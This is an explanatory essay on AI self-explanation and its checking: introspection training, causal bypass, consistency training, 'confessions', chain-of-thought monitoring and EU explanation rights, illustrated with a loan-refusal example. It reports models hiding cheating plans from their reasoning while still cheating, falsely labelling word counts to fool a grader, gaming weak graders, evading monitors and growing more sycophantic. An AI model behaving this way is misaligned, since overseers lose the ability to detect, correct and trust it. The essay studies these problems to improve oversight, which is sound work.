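The useful questions are usually about how a model works, and researchers can answer some of them with interpretability tools. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used such answers to train models to describe themselves. Their training covered three questions:

- What kind of input activates a given internal feature? The answer might be "city names".
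- What happens if activations from another input replace some of the model's own? Suppose the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace those at one point, the output may change to "Italy".
- What happens if part of the input is missing? Here the part was a hint added to a multiple-choice question.

The researchers first ran the relevant tool or experiment on a target model to get the correct answer. They then trained an explainer model to give that answer by minimising this loss:

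```
loss = − average over q of  log p( T(M, q) | q )

M        the target model
q        a question about M
T(M, q)  the answer found by the tool or experiment
p        the probability the explainer gives that answer
```

The loss is small when the explainer gives the correct answer a high probability. If privileged access helps, a model should learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. The table shows how often explainers were exactly right about whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and what it would be.

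| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made the largest difference. Without it, Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, like the models that follow hints without mentioning them. The trained Qwen also did better than the trained Llama on both tasks. On the hint task, however, a model can gain an advantage by working out how it would answer without the hint, as in Binder's experiment.

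The results on internal features show more clearly where the advantage may come from. Several models described features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model rated how closely their descriptions matched existing ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so a closely related model did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format.

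In this task, every explainer receives the activation pattern. The advantage may therefore come from reading a familiar format, which a similar model can also do. Li and colleagues link success to how similar the two models' activations are. The advantage is still useful in practice. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on features, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower.

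Li and colleagues also note that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they fine-tune the explainer but not the target, so the trained model describes an earlier version of itself. Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues (2026) later found that such models report the signals of their changed version, even though the correct answers in training came from the original. Memorised answers would have described the original, so this is some evidence that the reports follow the model's current state.

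Other researchers have trained models to describe what they have learned. In "Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models" (2025), Avichal Goel and colleagues start with many fine-tuned copies of a model, each changed in a known way. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached describes its own change. They can then attach it to a copy whose change they don't know. Later introspection adapters apply the idea to behaviour that researchers have implanted. An investigator could use one without knowing which behaviour to look for, but it may miss kinds of change that were not in its training.

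### Accurate reports that bypass their subject

A report has a causal bypass when it is correct but depends on something related to its subject instead of the subject itself. Suppose a pupil divides 252 by 198 and writes down the remainder, 54, and someone then asks her what is on the paper. She can answer correctly without looking, by doing the division again. But if someone has secretly changed the 54 to 53, she will answer 53 only if she looks at the paper.

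Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, used the same method on language models. They trained small Llama and Gemma models to report simple internal values, such as how active a neuron was when the model read a given word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports closely matched the natural values. The researchers then replaced those values while the model was running. Reports about neurons in the second layer could still follow the replaced values, with a correlation of up to 0.86, if the word came just before the question. For later layers and earlier words, the reports were no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from the surrounding text.

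The remedy was to replace values during training too:

```
loss = w × error on natural values
     + (1 − w) × error on replaced values
     + β × change in the model's ordinary output
```

The last term discourages training from changing the model's other behavior. This removed most of the bypass while keeping reports of natural values accurate. The advantage was greatest on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where the usual clues were less reliable.

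Models could not report on neurons or layers that had not been part of their training, which seriously limits the method. They reported on neurons through an added component that outputs a number, and Tang and colleagues concede that one could call the result simply a probe, an ordinary classifier or predictor that reads activations. The researchers do not claim to have found a representation about the model's own state.

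This affects how to interpret the other training results, because a model that learns to give correct answers about itself may have learned to predict them from its input. Only a test that changes the internal state independently of the input can rule this out. In such tests, some models meet the first condition, usually for a narrow kind of question and often only after training, but no experiment shows that a model meets the second. The models that reported accurately in Atkinson's work come closest to having a known internal cause for their reports, but a model could use the same stored preference to choose and to report without representing the fact that it has that preference.

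### Changing the description or the behaviour

All this training changes a model's description until it fits the model's behaviour. One can also keep the description and change the behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both as ways to make a model consistent with itself. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a conflict between two answers that both look reasonable. They propose adding a score for how well a group of answers fits together:

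```
maximise   L + λ × average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

L     the ordinary training objective
x, y  related questions and the model's answers to them
φ     0 if the answers are consistent, −1 if they are not
λ     how much consistency counts
```

One of the questions can be about the model itself. Suppose Charton's network could talk and claimed that it always finds the greatest common divisor. For 252 and 198 it would probably output 2 instead of 18, so φ would be −1. Training could change the description, so that the network reports picking the largest common divisor from its short list, or change the behaviour, so that it outputs 18. Either change would give the same consistency score.

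The two directions can also work in sequence. Pres and colleagues suggest asking a model to write a prompt that would make it break a given rule, and then running the prompt. If the model breaks the rule, it has predicted its own weakness correctly. Developers can then change the behaviour by training the model to refuse that prompt. Pres and colleagues conjecture that better-behaved models will be easier to explain and that models with accurate self-descriptions will be easier to control.

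Consistency alone is a poor goal because a network that outputs 1 for every pair of numbers, and describes itself as doing so, is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues mention a similar risk, that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious. They therefore recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers.

Consistency training can also strengthen a fault the model already has. Suppose a model corrects a mistaken sum when a user asks about it neutrally, but accepts the sum when the user sounds confident. Training can make the two answers agree by having the model always correct the mistake or always accept it, and the demand for consistency does not favour either. David Africa and A. Mani found in "Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment" (2026) that such training can amplify sycophancy in models built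 to study the problem.

If a model accurately describes itself as eager to please, φ does not push it to change. If developers instead train its behaviour to match its self-descriptions, a false description of a bad habit could create the habit. The ordinary objective can prevent this only if it penalises the habit, and it probably does not penalise faults that developers have overlooked.

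## What an examiner can rely on

Consistency training can make a model's description of itself match its behaviour, but outside examiners must still decide whether to believe the description. An auditor may need to judge whether a bank should keep using a model, a court may need to decide whether a refusal was lawful, and a rejected applicant may need to decide whether to appeal. How far they can rely on the model's self-description depends mostly on how it was checked.

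Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. One applicant earns €2,500 a month and pays €1,000 of it towards other debts. The bank refuses her on the model's recommendation, and the model's explanation is that her repayments are too high for her income. An examiner could have this explanation in any of four grades:

| Grade of checking | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Merely asserted | The statement itself |
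| Tested against behaviour | The same version of the model, and many runs |
| Tested against internal mechanisms | The model's weights, and specialists |
| Proved and machine-checked | A precise claim, and a system simple enough to prove it about |

### One refusal, checked four ways

If nobody has checked a model's explanation, the examiner knows only that the model produced it. For example, a model might refuse a loan and cite the applicant's debts. The examiner can confirm from her file that repayments take 40% of her income, which makes the explanation plausible, but the model may have based its decision on her postcode and cited her debts because banks usually do. The explanation is still useful because it takes almost no effort to produce and gives her something specific to dispute. If one of the debts belongs to someone with the same name, she can have the file corrected.

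The examiner can test the explanation by rerunning the application with repayments of €500, then with the original repayments and a different postcode. Since a model's answers can vary, each version needs perhaps 30 runs. If most of the refusals disappear with the lower repayments but persist with the different postcode, the explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on this application.

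The postcode could still matter for other people. Suppose the examiner changes only the postcode in 300 applications drawn at random from the bank's files, and no recommendation changes. If changing the postcode altered 1% of recommendations, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 applications would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1% for similar applications, but no number of runs can show that it is zero. An applicant can't run these tests unless the bank gives her or her representative access to the model.

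A test of internal mechanisms can look for influences that are hard to remove from the input. For example, the model might infer the applicant's neighbourhood from the name of her school. Researchers could swap the activity that represents the neighbourhood, as Baeumel and colleagues did with digits, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it changes, the explanation has left something out, but if it doesn't, the researchers may have missed the relevant part of the network. Such tests take skilled work and access that commercial developers rarely give, and the methods are imperfect even for sums of three-digit numbers.

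Suppose the bank had used a short program that refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 35% of their income. A proof checker could confirm that the program refuses exactly those people, so the postcode never affects the decision. The examiner could rely on this for every possible applicant, though the proof would not show that 35% is a fair limit.

### Why learned systems rarely come with proofs

A proof needs a precise claim. "The model refuses only people who would not repay" is a claim about the future, which nobody can prove from an application form. A certificate could confirm the arithmetic behind the 40%, but not that refusing was the right decision. "The postcode never changes the recommendation" is precise enough if the input is a fixed list of numbers. But a language model reads free text, which can reveal a neighbourhood in many ways, and nobody has a formal definition that covers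 them all.

Network size is another obstacle. In "Reluplex" (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 of the simple units that make checking hard. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Later tools handle larger networks, but language models have billions of weights. A proof like the one for Euclid's algorithm also needs an invariant, and a language model's procedure has no designer who could supply one.

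Developers can sometimes guarantee a property by building it into the system. They can restrict a scoring model so that a higher income never lowers the score, or leave the decision to a coded rule, as in the digitalis example. But a proof about the rule would not cover the language model's reading of the documents.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Most people cannot test the explanations a language model gives them, so it matters how those explanations affect their decisions. In "Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models" (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

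In "What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know", Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how likely its answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether the answers were right.

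Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, by Shramay Palta and colleagues and by Shutong Fan and colleagues, in which people often found explanations persuasive even though the model was wrong. This fits Hong and Roth's finding that explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions far more than their accuracy.

Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions, but that doesn't mean they never help. Kim and Steyvers used questions with known answers, and a loan officer with the applicant's file can check more than their participants could. Expertise also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning behind it.

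### Judging a self-report by the action it enables

In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make and act on informed decisions. In medicine, for instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would treat the explanation as an argument to evaluate, not an account of how the model works.

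Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they want explanations to be both faithful and actionable. These two positions seem to conflict, because a good argument is useful wherever it came from. Whether faithfulness matters depends on the action. The loan officer can check that repayments take 40% of the applicant's income and decide whether that justifies a refusal, whatever caused the model's recommendation. But if the applicant spends a year paying off debts in order to qualify, and the recommendation was really based on her postcode, she will have wasted that year by relying on the explanation.

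Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiment. They propose comparing decisions made with and without explanations on accuracy, time taken, and how often people wrongly override the system, which would measure more than trust. They also suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful but technical methods into plain words. A model can leave out or invent causes in the process, so they recommend a separate step to verify the text.

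### How rewards shape self-reports

Training can make self-reports less honest. Suppose a model skips an applicant's payslips and admits it. If the admission lowers its score, training makes admissions rarer but may not make the model skip payslips less often. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in "Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation" (2025). When they penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans but continued to cheat.

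OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to remove this pressure. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it can therefore collect both rewards. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can report themselves and keep what they gained.

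In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to convince the grader, but the first sentence did not have 12 words. In its confession, the model said it had not met this requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it had broken them in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it had broken them in only a tenth, the figure would be 44%.

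In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The weak grader gave the main answers increasingly high scores, while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful report backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a false story that will pass the grader.

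This may stop being true as models get better at predicting which false statements will pass. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* includes the objection that verifying a report that nothing is wrong requires a grader to check the whole answer, which is as hard as the original problem. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept, and the published figures are its own.

Confessions also depend on what the model can detect. OpenAI found that most of the unreported violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. In the loan case, a confession might reveal that the model had skipped the payslips, but it would probably not reveal an effect of the postcode that the model could not detect.

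### Reading a model's written reasoning

Monitorability is how well a person or another model can spot a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described such reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee models. OpenAI also says this monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to. Most of the evidence comes from such tests, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

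The same document reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies on written reasoning, part of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that repeatedly passes its activations through some of the same layers, which lets it do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an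 industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. If a model writes that it will invent a payslip, the bank has a strong reason to investigate, though finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of good behaviour. Reading it also takes little effort, since another model can do it for every application. And a model may need to write down its steps to complete a difficult task, which makes them harder to leave out. OpenAI likewise thinks that evasion may be limited largely to tasks that need little reasoning.

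Other checks can catch violations that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Suppose reading the reasoning detects 60% of violations and checking a log of the model's actions also detects 60%. If their failures are independent, together they detect 84%, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. A model trying to avoid detection may defeat both checks at once, so the real figure could be much lower. Confessions may help, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning. OpenAI continues to monitor Astra's reasoning as an extra layer of protection, and it also calls for audit methods that don't depend on reading it.

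### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this means in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the company's automated assessment (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press summary).

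The company told the customer that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to the CJEU judgment, the information the company supplied suggested that her credit was very good, but she was refused because of an assessment that she could not pay. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also asked for a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check the company's explanation.

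The Court ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, and the company cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation that tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

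Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations make using the output of a high-risk AI system. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The article can cover a loan refusal even if a bank employee takes part in the decision, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This restriction may limit the article's practical effect, according to an argument published by AlgoSoc.

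Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry. Amendments in July 2026 delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendments did not postpone apply from 2 August. However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit assessment, those rules apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how far an applicant can use Article 86 before then.

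The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's standard should also define what counts as an explanation under Article 86. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it asks for official guidelines requiring explanations to give people enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it.

### Whether a model's own account could be enough

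These duties fall on the organisations that use a system, so a bank could not meet them just by passing on what its model wrote. A language model can easily write a short, clear explanation, but the Court also requires the explanation to describe what was "actually applied", and the bank has no good reason to believe that an untested self-report does so.

Testing the model's behaviour could largely meet the Court's standard. Suppose the bank reruns the application and finds that the model recommends approval once repayments fall below €800. The bank can tell the applicant this, which is the kind of information the Court suggested, and it is true whether or not the model could have reported it. The model can help phrase the explanation if someone checks the wording against the tests. But Dun & Bradstreet's case concerned a credit score, for which the expert could ask to see a formula. The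 Court did not have to decide what a company must do if even the developers cannot state the procedure.

Article 86 also requires the bank to explain what role the model played in the decision. This information has to come from the bank's own files rather than the model's output, because the model has no record of whether an employee reviewed its recommendation or simply approved it. The bank should also keep the exact input and the model version it used, or nobody will be able to reproduce the refusal when the applicant challenges it.
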